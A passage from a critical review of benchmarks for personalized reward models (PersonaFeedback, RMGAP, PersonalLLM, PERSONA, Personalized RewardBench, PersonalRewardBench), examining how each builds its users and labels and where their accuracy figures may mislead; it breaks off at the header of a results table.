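One of Tao and colleagues' two replies to such worries is that they screened out personas that relied on stereotypes. This probably makes the personas less formulaic, but evaluators can still judge a well-rounded persona by its occupation or hometown. The screening also removed "internally contradictory" and unrealistic personas, and some users who don't fit stereotypes may have looked contradictory to the annotators.

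The other reply is that Tao and colleagues pooled all the answers and found little correlation between being the chosen answer and any of the five quality ratings. They take this to mean that the labels capture something the ratings miss. But a pooled correlation can be close to zero even when the higher-rated answer is the chosen one in every pair. If verbosity ratings varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen answer were always 0.2 more verbose than its rival, picking the more verbose answer would always be right. The correlation over all answers would still be only about 0.10, because the differences between questions would be much larger than the difference within each pair. Since the test is made of pairs, the 84% is the relevant figure.

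A training experiment by Tao and colleagues raises the same doubt about reward models built for this task. They made 10,000 training pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen answer with the persona and the rejected answer without it. They then compared training on a mix of these and 3,632 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of general helpfulness ratings, with training on HelpSteer2 alone.

| Reward model trained from | Training data | Specific, easy | Specific, hard |
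|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 33.6% | 54.7% |
| | HelpSteer2 and persona pairs | 85.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 59.6% | 62.7% |
| | HelpSteer2 and persona pairs | 88.7% | 64.8% |

Tao and colleagues count this as an effective way to improve personalization. A model with half a billion parameters did slightly better on easy pairs than INF-ORM, which has 70 billion. However, a reward model could learn from this data to prefer answers full of personal details, whoever those details describe. That preference would help greatly when only one answer is personalized and very little when both are. The results fit this pattern, with gains of 52 and 29 points in the easy tier and about two in the hard tier. Giving the trained models another user's persona, as some experiments on other tests do, would show whether their scores depend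 on the details matching the user.

PersonaFeedback therefore measures how well a model agrees with nine people's shared view of a written character, though an unknown part of the score reflects general response quality. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators' judgments are subjective and that the personas may simplify real users. Finding out whether people who resemble a persona would make the same choices would require asking them.

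### A request that implies the preference

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents its invented user only in the request, without a profile. The request describes a situation that calls for a certain style of answer.

The starting prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety came from public datasets, and each was paired with four styles. Each style set a level from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Any two of the four styles had to differ by at least 8 steps in total across these five traits, out of a possible 20. Language models from a pool of seven then wrote one answer in each style.

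Next, a model read all four answers and wrote four new requests, each with a scenario that made one answer the natural choice. The model was told not to name a style outright. Other models added two paraphrases of each request, so an item has four answers and 12 requests. The benchmark contains 1,097 items and 13,164 requests. Two language models checked quality, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the items.

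One item is about the meaning of armed robbery. In one request, the user is preparing legal documents and needs a "precise, objective definition", which matches a formal, two-sentence answer. In another, the user is explaining the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop, which matches a long, chatty answer. A third user wants only the basics, without legal jargon. These requests come close to naming the answer's style, despite the instruction to the request writer.

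Chance is 25% for Best-of-N and 50% for pairwise accuracy, as on RewardBench 2. A model that always ranks the four answers in the same order also scores at chance, because each answer is correct for a quarter of the requests, so favoring long or polished answers doesn't help. This extends to four answers the protection that Pitis and colleagues built into RPR by reversing which of two answers is correct.

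Zhou and Li tested 15 models, some with several scoring methods, for a total of 24 configurations. They also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request. The table below adds two reference rows that follow from the design.

| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
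| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one score per answer | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of calling the answer good | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grades from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| A fixed ranking for every request | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The best configuration, Qwen3-235B, got 49.27% on Best-of-N, almost twice the chance level. An 8-billion-parameter reward model came within 0.11 points of it, which suggests that size isn't the main obstacle. If the three comparisons in an item were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70% would put the right answer first only 34% of the time. The actual rate is 49%, so successes cluster within items. When a model correctly identifies what a request calls for, it tends to score the right answer above all three alternatives.

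Some of the low scores may reflect the scoring method. The judges' instructions cover relevance, accuracy and usefulness but not whether the style suits the user. A judge that gives whole-number grades also often gives two answers the same grade, and Zhou and Li count a tie as a miss. Ties are probably why Llama-3.1-8B, when it graded answers from 1 to 10, scored 9.6% on Best-of-N, far below random guessing.

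Consistency is harder to interpret than accuracy, because a model that ignored the user's situation could score 100% on consistency by ranking the answers identically every time. High consistency is useful only when accuracy is also high, as it is for the Skywork model.

Some reward models were tested on both RMGAP and PersonaFeedback, and their scores show why the chance level isn't enough to compare the tests. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 74.4% on PersonaFeedback and 64.7% on RMGAP. The lower score is better evidence that the model adapted to what the user wanted, because it is almost 15 points above the most a model with fixed preferences can get, while 74.4% is only two or three points above the verbosity score. RM-Mistral-7B fell from 77.4% on PersonaFeedback to 50.0% on RMGAP. Its RMGAP scores may not have depended on the situation described in the request,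 or there may have been an error in the run.

The results reflect how closely a model reads a request more than how well it personalizes. The preference is part of the question and always applies, so the model never has to find it in a profile or decide whether an old wish is still relevant. The labels also rest on the assumption that people in a given situation want the obvious style, but someone drafting legal documents might well prefer the plain explanation. Zhou and Li list the lack of human-written text, cultural context and user background among the limitations, and they did not test whether a better score leads to a better assistant.

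### Users assembled from reward models

For tests of how well a system learns from past choices, the designer needs a large population with varied tastes. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, generate one without describing anybody. They collected 10,402 prompts, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored all the answers with ten existing reward models. A user is a set of weights for those reward models. User i's score for answer y to prompt x is

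R_i(x, y) = w_1 × RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 × RM_10(x, y)

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The arithmetic resembles PAL's mixture of prototypes, but PAL estimates the weights from a person's choices, while here the weights create the person.

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares of a whole. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. A very small α makes each user nearly a copy of one reward model, while a large α brings every user's tastes close to the same average.

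The main experiments use α = 0.05. With ten reward models, the expected sum of a user's squared weights is (1 + α) / (1 + 10α), or 0.70. The largest weight is never smaller than the sum of squared weights, so on average at least 70% of a user's weight goes to a single reward model. A thousand such users therefore resemble variations on ten tastes more than a thousand separate tastes. If one reward model's scores range from −10 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, the first can dominate the weighted sum of scores even with a small weight, unless the designer rescales them.

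Zollo and colleagues compared their users with persona prompting, in which a model judges answers after reading a description of a person. They gave one reward model 1,000 descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, and had it choose among the eight answers for each.

| | Weighted users | Persona prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where one answer won a majority of users | about half | close to 90% |
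| Prompts where at least five answers had a supporter | about 60% | about 30% |

They conclude that persona prompting produces preferences only about half as diverse. That is clearly true for this baseline, but the baseline is a single reward model trained to score answers to questions, and it may have made little use of the persona description. The general judges in PersonaFeedback did better when they had the persona, so a stronger language model might have produced more variety. The comparison is good evidence against adding personas to an ordinary reward model's input, but weaker evidence against persona prompting in general.

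More variety isn't necessarily more realistic, since users who picked answers at random would be more diverse than either population. Zollo and colleagues therefore tested their population on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the recorded answers of many Americans. They measured how closely the spread of the simulated users' answers matched the public's, with 1 as a perfect match. The simulated population scored 0.839 for the United States as a whole, and it matched 59 of 60 demographic groups more closely than any language model in the comparison did.

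That result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the language models in the comparison came from an older study. OpenAI's small early model ada also matched most groups much better than the more capable text-davinci-003 did. For Black respondents, ada scored 0.823 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.702. The measure may give higher scores to any source whose answers are spread over the options. It also compares whole populations on opinion questions, so it can't show that any simulated user resembles a real one or that simulated users choose realistically between AI answers.

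One item in the dataset shows the problem with perfectly decisive users. The prompt is a request for five words that rhyme with "cat", and the eight answers are nearly the same list, with "bat", "hat" and "mat" in slightly different formats. A simulated user would still choose the same favorite every time, while a real person would probably be indifferent and might choose differently the next day.

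It also helps that these users have no age, job or nationality, because a model has to infer their tastes from past choices and can't rely on stereotypes. However, a model's score can still rise because its answers are better in general. Zollo and colleagues gave a small assistant, Llama3-8B, examples of answers that a user had liked or disliked, then scored its next answer with that user's formula. Even disliked answers deliberately mislabeled as liked could improve the score over no examples. The researchers point out that the examples came from stronger models, so copying them improved the assistant's answers for almost anyone. Correctly labeled examples helped more, and only that extra improvement can reflect learning about the user.

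In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave the assistant examples from similar users in a simulated database of 10,000. Their best method for finding similar users slightly outperformed using only the user's own history, which was often irrelevant to the new question. Similar users are easy to find in this database because every simulated user is a mixture of the same ten reward models. Real people's tastes may overlap less neatly, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users represent people faithfully. They compare the dataset to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose task of distinguishing 120 dog breeds was unrealistic but still led to useful methods.

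### Personas built on census records

The *PERSONA* testbed (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) is based on persona prompting and was designed to give researchers a population they could return to. A dataset such as PRISM records what real people thought of certain answers, but those people are no longer available to judge a new model's answers.

The personas are based on US census microdata, which contain individual survey responses, so combinations of attributes such as age, income and schooling occur about as often as in the population. Each record was given a personality profile, core values and quirks, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended traits such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also filtered out inconsistent combinations, about 8.5% of the total, leaving 1,586 personas. The census data make the population's composition realistic, but GPT-4 supplies the personas' preferences among AI answers, which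 the census doesn't cover.

The 3,868 prompts come from PRISM, after GPT-4 removed questions unlikely to divide opinion. Castricato and colleagues paired prompts with personas at random so that a model couldn't learn to associate a topic with the group that most often raises it and adopt that group's opinions. PersonaFeedback instead matches prompts to personas by occupation and background.

For each preference pair, GPT-4 answered the prompt without the persona and then rewrote the answer to reflect the persona's values. Castricato and colleagues assume that the persona always prefers the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the persona, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers, so this figure mostly measures how well it recognizes its own attempt at personalization.

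This makes the 317,200 pairs easy to misuse as a test of reward models. The rewrite is always the right choice, so a model that learned to spot rewrites could score close to 100% without reading the persona. A harder test could pair a persona's own rewrite with one that GPT-4 made for another persona for the same prompt. Both answers would be personalized, so a model would need the persona to tell which one fits. The data would allow this because each persona has 150 prompts drawn from the same 3,000, so an average prompt in that set has rewrites for about 79 personas.

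In the benchmark that Castricato and colleagues built on this population, an assistant writes an answer, and a judge given the persona decides whether the answer needs revision to suit that person. Assistants that weren't given the persona passed about 5% of the time. This low rate shows that the judge requires visible adaptation, but it doesn't show that a real person like the persona would have been unhappy with the original answer.

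Every model did best when it first summarized the parts of the persona that mattered for the question. Ma and colleagues got a similar benefit from turning a user's old posts into a list of likely wishes. The persona summaries most often left out age and lifestyle, which may mean the models treated these attributes as irrelevant to most PRISM questions.

Castricato and colleagues also tested which attributes affected the simulated judgments. They created 40 short personas for each attribute, added the attribute to a copy of each, and compared the choices of the two versions. No single attribute dominated. The experiment can show that an attribute changes the choice, but not whether a real person's choice would change in the same way. For instance, a stereotype about people with a disability could change the choice just as an accurate belief could.

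Eighty people imitated 20 of the personas, four to each, and chose between answers to ten questions. GPT-4's choices matched the majority's with a kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which corresponds to agreement on 80% to 90% of choices if each side of a pair wins about half the time.

Castricato and colleagues treat this as support for using language models in place of human participants. It shows that GPT-4 plays a written character much as people do. But the participants were also third-person judges, and nobody who fitted the descriptions checked their guesses, so it doesn't show how often such judges agree with the actual user. Castricato and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may be worse at playing people from underrepresented groups, and that the results may not hold outside the United States because all the personas are American.

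## Answers written to a real user's criteria: Personalized RewardBench

Personalized RewardBench, which Ma and colleagues released in April 2026, has real users instead of invented ones. They asked questions online and explained in writing what they needed to know, and a language model turned each explanation into a list of rubric aspects. (PersonalRewardBench, by Ryan and colleagues, is a different benchmark, which uses real users' choices.)

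### Where the criteria come from

The questions and rubric aspects come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), an earlier dataset for testing personalized answers. It is built from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where each post has a title phrased as a question and a body that gives the details. *LaMP-QA* uses the title as the user's question and the same person's earlier posts as the user profile, and hides the body from the model that answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro read each body and listed the aspects that an answer should address, with evidence from the text and a reason each one mattered to the asker.

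The same model removed questions whose answer would be the same for anyone or whose body didn't make clear what the asker needed. Salemi and Zamani then reviewed 500 of the remaining questions and judged that knowing something about the user would help in answering almost all of them. For another 100, two annotators rated how well the aspects matched the post, giving an average of 4.9 out of 5.

Ma and colleagues cite that rating when they call the criteria human-validated. The rating is good evidence that the lists reflect what people wrote. But the askers took no part, and Salemi and Zamani point out that people may leave things out of a post or not know what they need.

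The aspects describe what the user wanted from this one answer, and they come from the current post, not the earlier ones. In the PhD item, one aspect is a comparison of the proposed methods, which a reader might or might not guess from the student's old posts. If someone who has posted only about guitars asks about a family funeral, the old posts will probably be of little help in predicting the aspects.

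The filters also don't remove criteria that nearly everyone would share. Su, Liu and colleagues, in *CoPA*, instead looked for cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus, and used them to derive six factors for scoring personalized answers. A test made this way is more likely to contain preferences that a model couldn't guess from the question.

### Two answers from one model

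Ma and colleagues used all the test questions in LaMP-QA: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. Each question comes from a different user and has about five aspects. They instructed Gemini-3-Flash to match the user's style and interests in both answers, and varied only the instruction about the aspects.

Personalized RewardBench avoids a flaw in PersonaFeedback's easy tier, where the correct answer was often the only personalized one. Both of its answers mention the user's past, so a model can't succeed by preferring personal details. But because both were written to suit the profile, checking which one suits it better may not help much. The profile helps mainly if the model can infer from it what the hidden post asked for.

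Both answers also include details from the posts in the user's profile, as in the PhD item, so a reward model tested without the profile still receives some information about the user.

Five annotators divided the 5,660 answers among them and rated each from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the rubric. When they found an answer unsatisfactory, they wrote a critique, which a model used to rewrite it. The first round changed 156 of the 2,830 items and the second changed 26. A single final checker then approved everything. Because the annotators rated different answers, their agreement can't be measured.

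### Scores without the user

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the models in the main comparison, which leaves out the user's posts. The last column is the average over all 2,830 items, calculated from the three domain scores.

| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (judge) | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| InternLM2-7B (reward model) | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
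| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judge) | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.1 (judge) | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-V2, 1 billion parameters (reward model) | 62.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B (reward model) | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |

Gemini-3-Flash has the highest score in any domain, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues conclude from this that the best reward models struggle with personalization and that general training doesn't capture what individual users want.

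That conclusion doesn't follow from these scores. They are profile-blind accuracies, or close to it, so they don't show how well a model uses a profile. A high score in this condition is a weakness in a personalization test. Gemini-3-Flash picked the right answer for about three users in four without reading their posts, whereas models given RPR's reversed pairs without the criterion scored about 50%. Because each question has only one asker, a better guesser could score even higher without the profile.

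Ma and colleagues left the profile out for two sensible reasons: ordinary reward models don't learn to use one in training, and omitting it allows all models to be compared on equal terms. They also acknowledge that the scores are above chance because some of the personal criteria overlap with what people want in general, as in the PhD item.

It is not certain that the judges were blind to the profile, because the prompt that Ma and colleagues print for them includes the user's past posts. They presumably left the posts out of the main comparison, since they state that the profile is absent unless otherwise noted. If they didn't, the posts could have raised or lowered the judges' scores.

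Answer order may also have lowered the judges' scores. Ma and colleagues randomized the order of the two answers once per item, which prevents a systematic advantage or disadvantage from a preference for the first answer but still leaves some verdicts to chance. In the LaMP-QA work, Salemi and Zamani found that Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters changed its choice in 78% of cases when they reversed the order. Shown one random order, such a judge could be right at most 61% of the time, if it were right in all of the 22% of cases where its choice stayed the same and in half of the other 78%. Newer judges are probably much more consistent, but running both orders would have shown whether order affected their scores.

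### Adding the user's history

Adding the raw posts lowered average accuracy in every family of models. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch with training. The ten old posts may also contain little that bears on the choice, so that they mostly add noise.

The remedy was a planner, the intermediate model that turns the posts into a list of likely wishes. In the PhD item, a good planner would output something like "communication with the supervisor" and "effect on productivity", and the reward model would only have to check which answer covers them. Adding the planner brought accuracy back to the level without a profile and often above it.

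The planner comes from the LaMP-QA work, where its purpose was to help a model write answers, not judge them. Salemi and Zamani fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to predict the aspects. Another model then used the predictions to write an answer, and a judge gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each true aspect. The score is the average divided by 2, so an answer with 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 points on five aspects gets 0.4. These are the average test scores over the three domains:

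| Model writing the answer | No history | A random user's history | The asker's history | The asker's history and the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

Salemi and Zamani conclude that the profiles contain useful information about the individual, because the asker's own history worked much better than a random user's. But the random history did worse than no history at all, and for GPT-4o-mini this harm accounts for nearly the whole difference between the two. The asker's own history raised the model's average score by only 0.003, and lowered its score on lifestyle questions from 0.511 to 0.488. Irrelevant posts can pull an answer off topic, so the difference between the two histories doesn't show that relevant posts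 improve answers.

The history clearly helped Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 also had the most room to improve, since it scored only 0.327 without it. The "up to 39%" improvement in the paper's abstract is also Gemma 2's, and it includes the planner.

It's hard to tell how much of the planner's benefit comes from the user's history. The LaMP-QA training set has more than 24,000 questions with their aspects, so a planner can learn what people on these websites usually want when they ask a certain kind of question. It might predict "communication with the supervisor" from the title alone, which would help a reward model on this benchmark but would reflect askers in general. Training a planner on titles without any history, or giving the existing planner another user's posts, would show how much the user's own history adds.

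The planner may also perform worse because its training data list too few aspects. To save money, Salemi and Zamani used a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, to extract the aspects for the training questions. It listed about three per question, compared with nearly five in the test set. A planner that imitates those shorter lists will tend to leave out some of the criteria used in the test.

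### What "without a profile" means for the fine-tuned models

If the problem is a mismatch with training, training reward models with profiles should fix it. Ma and colleagues tried this with five methods, each on two sizes of Llama. The training pairs came from Chatbot Arena users, and Qwen3.5-9B wrote a short persona for each user from their questions. The table shows percent accuracy over all 2,830 items, again calculated from the domain scores.

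| Method | 3 billion, "without" | 3 billion, "with" | 8 billion, "without" | 8 billion, "with" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 67.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 67.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 66.3 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| VPL | 55.0 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| PAL | 58.8 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 55.7 |

Accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and Ma and colleagues conclude that awareness of the profile is critical for a personalized reward model. Their appendix makes the comparison much less clear, because the "without" version of Bradley-Terry receives the question "together with the profile-style user context", and the "with" version receives the same context plus the persona summary. The 3.8-point gain for the smaller model is therefore the benefit of adding a summary to user information the model already had, and neither 67.0% nor 65.3% is an accuracy measured without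 profile information.

SynthesizeMe's row is identical to Bradley-Terry's, as are its scores in every domain. SynthesizeMe originally wrote a persona from a user's past choices, but this benchmark has no past choices. In Ma and colleagues' adaptation, the model follows the Bradley-Terry training procedure and takes the same persona, so the two rows seem to be one experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

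GPO offers the cleanest comparison because its "without" version gets only the question and the answers. Adding the persona gained 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger, or about 67 and 25 items out of 2,830. For VPL and PAL, the appendix describes how the profile enters the model but not what replaces it in the "without" version. Ma and colleagues also don't list these two among the methods for which they held all other settings fixed.

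PAL also had to be changed substantially for this benchmark. It normally learns each user's mixture of prototype preferences from that user's choices, but here a small network had to predict the mixture from five recent posts. The larger model without a profile scored exactly 50%, but this is weak evidence of how PAL performs with the data it was designed for.

Even GPO's gains may be smaller than the variation between runs. The 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scores 59.3% over all items in the main comparison, while the model of the same name and size scores 65.3% in the "without" condition of the profile experiment. The cause of this six-point difference isn't clear, but it is larger than almost every gain in the table. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a gain of one or two points is more than random variation.

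### Whether the rejected answer is worse for everyone

Leaving personalization aside, the benchmark's design depends on the two answers being equally good in general. Ma and colleagues say that the human ratings confirm this and that the answers differ "exclusively" in how well they serve the user. These are the average ratings over all items, out of 5:

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
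| Factuality | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.89 | 1.46 |

The chosen and rejected answers differ most, by far, in rubric fit. But the chosen answers also scored higher on all three general qualities in all three domains. For helpfulness, they averaged 4.89 to 4.97 depending on the domain, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected answers.

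The average helpfulness gap of 0.53 points on a five-point scale could matter a great deal in a pairwise test. Suppose the two answers in a pair either tie on helpfulness or differ by one point in favor of the chosen one. The chosen answer would then be more helpful in 53% of pairs. A model that always picked the more helpful answer, and guessed when there was a tie, would be right about 76% of the time, which is roughly Gemini-3-Flash's best score. If the gap instead came from fewer pairs with a difference of three points each, the same strategy would be right about 59% of the time. Determining which case is closer to the truth would require the ratings for individual pairs, not just the averages.

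In the benchmark's defense, the annotators had the rubric when they rated the answers. Someone who knows that the student wanted advice about the supervisor will find an answer without it less helpful, so some of the gap in helpfulness probably comes from counting the personal criterion twice. The gap in factuality is harder to explain this way, since leaving out an aspect doesn't make an answer false. Raters who didn't know the criteria could have given a cleaner measure of general quality.

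Ma and colleagues also tested whether style alone could identify the better answer. Classifiers that used only stylistic features scored 61% to 65%. The two kinds of answer therefore differ somewhat in style, which isn't surprising when one prompt tells the writer to include things and the other tells it to avoid them. Several of the reward models score only a few points higher than these classifiers.

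This doesn't show that the off-the-shelf reward models rely on style. A classifier learns from labeled examples which features go with the chosen answers, and the reward models weren't trained to do this. The paraphrase test is better evidence. When Ma and colleagues had the answers reworded, the models' accuracy changed little, and it should have dropped more if the models had been relying on phrasing. But a paraphrase keeps the content, so this test can't rule out that the rejected answer is less complete or less relevant for any reader.

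For several models, the accuracy that Ma and colleagues list for the original wording in the paraphrase test differs from the accuracy in their main comparison, and they don't explain why. A new random order of the answers could change a judge's score but not the score of a reward model that grades each answer separately, so a mismatch for such a reward model would suggest different items or settings. The comparison between original and reworded answers is still fair if both used the same items and settings, but it may not show how robust the main scores are.

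### The gap between 76% and 98%

Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's posts and the true rubric aspects. Its accuracy rose to 97.8% on arts, 99.1% on lifestyle and 98.6% on society, with a total of 41 errors in 2,830 items. They conclude that the labels are consistent and that the lower scores in the main comparison come from the models' fundamental inability to infer and apply what individual users want.

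The labels seem consistent with the criteria. However, Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the answers, so it was identifying which of its own answers it had written to meet the criteria, and it was given those criteria to do so. This shows that the model followed its instructions when writing, but not that the asker would have preferred the chosen answer. The asker might have found the other answer more useful, or cared most about something they never wrote down.

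The explanation for the lower scores is at most half right. Gemini-3-Flash applies the criteria almost perfectly when it has them, so applying them is evidently not the difficulty, and the gap of about 24 points between its two overall scores reflects their absence. The gap doesn't show that the model fails to infer the criteria from a user's history, because the main comparison gave it no history. Measuring inference would require giving the model the posts without the rubric and seeing how much of the gap it closed.

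The existing results suggest that current methods close little of this gap. Raw posts lowered accuracy on average, and the persona added between one and four points for the fine-tuned models with controlled comparisons. LaMP-QA has a similar gap on the writing side. Salemi and Zamani report that replacing the planner's predictions with the true aspects improved the scores for Qwen 2.5's answers by 155% to 208%. They must mean that the scores rose to 155% to 208% of those with the planner's predictions, because an increase of that size would push two of the three domains above the maximum score of 1. Either way, the planner had missed much of what the askers wanted.

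It's unclear how much better any method could do. The criteria come from a text that the model doesn't see, about a situation that may be new. A model can score 98% when told the criteria, but it may not be able to reach that score by inferring them from ten old posts. The limit might be 80% or 95%. Asking people to predict the criteria from the user's history would give a rough estimate, particularly if others tried to predict them from only the title.

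The missing information may often be easier to get in ordinary use. These askers had explained what they wanted directly below the title, and the benchmark removed that explanation. Someone using an assistant can include the same explanation in the request or answer a follow-up question. A reward model would then need to apply the user's stated criteria, which Gemini-3-Flash already does well.

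## Tests built on choices real users made

PersonalRewardBench, by Ryan and colleagues, uses users' own choices as labels, so nobody has to guess what a user would have wanted. In Personalized RewardBench, by contrast, the people who asked the questions never saw the answers written for them. But some real choices are between answers the user liked almost equally, or have reasons that don't appear in any profile.

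### Two records of real choices

One part of the benchmark comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. It has no survey of these users, so the only evidence of their tastes is what they typed and how they voted. They are also unusual, because their most popular topics are software errors and AI itself, and many come to test the models rather than to get help.

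The other part comes from PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. Its 1,396 participants from around the world gave demographic details and wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. Each then held five or six conversations, with an emphasis on values and controversial subjects. At each turn, several models answered, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

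Ryan and colleagues split each set of ratings into preference pairs and drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10 points. If someone rates four answers 90, 70, 40 and 35, five of the six possible pairs remain. These five are not independent pieces of evidence, because a model that recognizes the top answer as the favorite gets three of them right.

### Filtering for disagreement

Many of these choices are unsuitable for testing personalization because the request has one right answer or one of the models failed at it. Ryan and colleagues therefore apply three filters.

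| Pairs remaining (users in brackets) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Requests open to personalization | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which LLM judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

(Some of their tables give 720 PRISM users, but the training, validation and test groups add up to 723.)

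The second filter uses GPT-4o-mini to classify requests by whether reasonable people could disagree about how to answer them. It keeps requests like "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" and removes ones like "What is 2+2?" The model's labels matched those of Ryan and colleagues 83% of the time, so a fair number of unsuitable requests probably got through.

For the third filter, five language models judge each pair with the answers shown in both orders and without any information about the user. Ryan and colleagues remove the pairs on which all five models pick the same answer, because the choice was probably too obvious to be personal if the user picked it too, and a user who picked the other answer may have done so by mistake or as a joke.

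Removing the pairs on which the judges are unanimous pushes profile-blind accuracy toward 50%. Suppose the judges are unanimous on 60 of 100 pairs. Users agree with them on 48 of those, and with the majority of judges on 22 of the other 40. A model that always follows the majority is right on 70% of all the pairs, but on only 55% of those left after the unanimous ones are removed. In Ryan and colleagues' main experiments, LLM judges without a profile scored between 51.7% and 56.7%. The best judge in Ma and colleagues' main comparison scored 74.8%, so a general sense of quality helps much less on Ryan and colleagues' test, at least for these judges.

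The filter can only remove choices that are obvious to its five judge models, which date from 2024. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, is also among the models tested, so the filter is partly responsible for its low score without a profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, reached 68.1% on Chatbot Arena without a profile. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained it on these votes, which are public. It may also be better at judging what people like.

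A bigger problem is that filtering for disagreement among judges probably raises the share of noisy labels. Judges may disagree because the answers suit different tastes or because they are about equally good, and the filter keeps both kinds of pair. When the answers are about equally good, the user's choice could be close to random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer only slightly better made the same choice again just 58.6% of the time.

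The filter also removes some of the most informative choices, those that a model could predict only by knowing the user. For example, if a user who wants one-line answers picks one that all five judges consider too thin, the filter discards that choice as a likely mistake.

### From a handful of votes to a persona

Half of the users are reserved for testing. For each of them, the first 50% of conversations are available for learning, the next 20% are for validation, and the last 30% are the test. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so a method gets three or four to learn from, one or two for validation, and about two to predict.

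SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' own method, tries to get as much as it can from these few choices. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a past request and its two answers, speculates about what the user might like, and predicts the user's choice. It knows nothing else about the user. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the reasoning.
2. The method repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices. It keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the held-out choices.
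3. The model turns those explanations into a short persona.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the method again tries ten sets of past choices and keeps the set that works best as examples.

The judge then reads the persona and the examples before comparing two new answers. Nothing is retrained for each user, and people can read the persona, unlike the vectors that VPL and PAL produce. Ryan and colleagues did optimize the instructions for writing personas, using PRISM's training and validation users, and found that the instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena.

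Checking the explanations makes sense because a choice doesn't come with a reason. A model might attribute someone's choice of the longer recipe to a love of detail, an explanation that should fail if the person later picks short answers. But one or two held-out choices can't separate ten candidate explanations well, since about half would pass a single held-out pair by luck.

The first step may also discard a user's surprising choices, which would be more informative than conventional ones. The model has no information about the user at that point, so it will tend to predict conventional choices correctly and is most likely to get surprising ones wrong and throw them out.

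Ryan and colleagues tested the personas against what PRISM users had said they wanted. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether a persona and a user's statement were a strong match. Of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 56.1% matched their own user's statement, compared with 46% to 47% when paired with a randomly chosen user's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 50.2% matched their own user's statement, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over random pairing.

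They describe this as reasonable overlap with the users' actual preferences. It looks fairly weak to a skeptical reader, because a persona that fits a stranger almost as often as its owner must consist largely of things most people want. The groups that Ryan and colleagues found among the Chatbot Arena personas also suggest this. "Analytical depth", "structured information" and "accuracy and precision" were among the largest, while only eight personas were about humor.

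### What the judges gained

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for Llama models of three sizes used as judges, with 95% intervals.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
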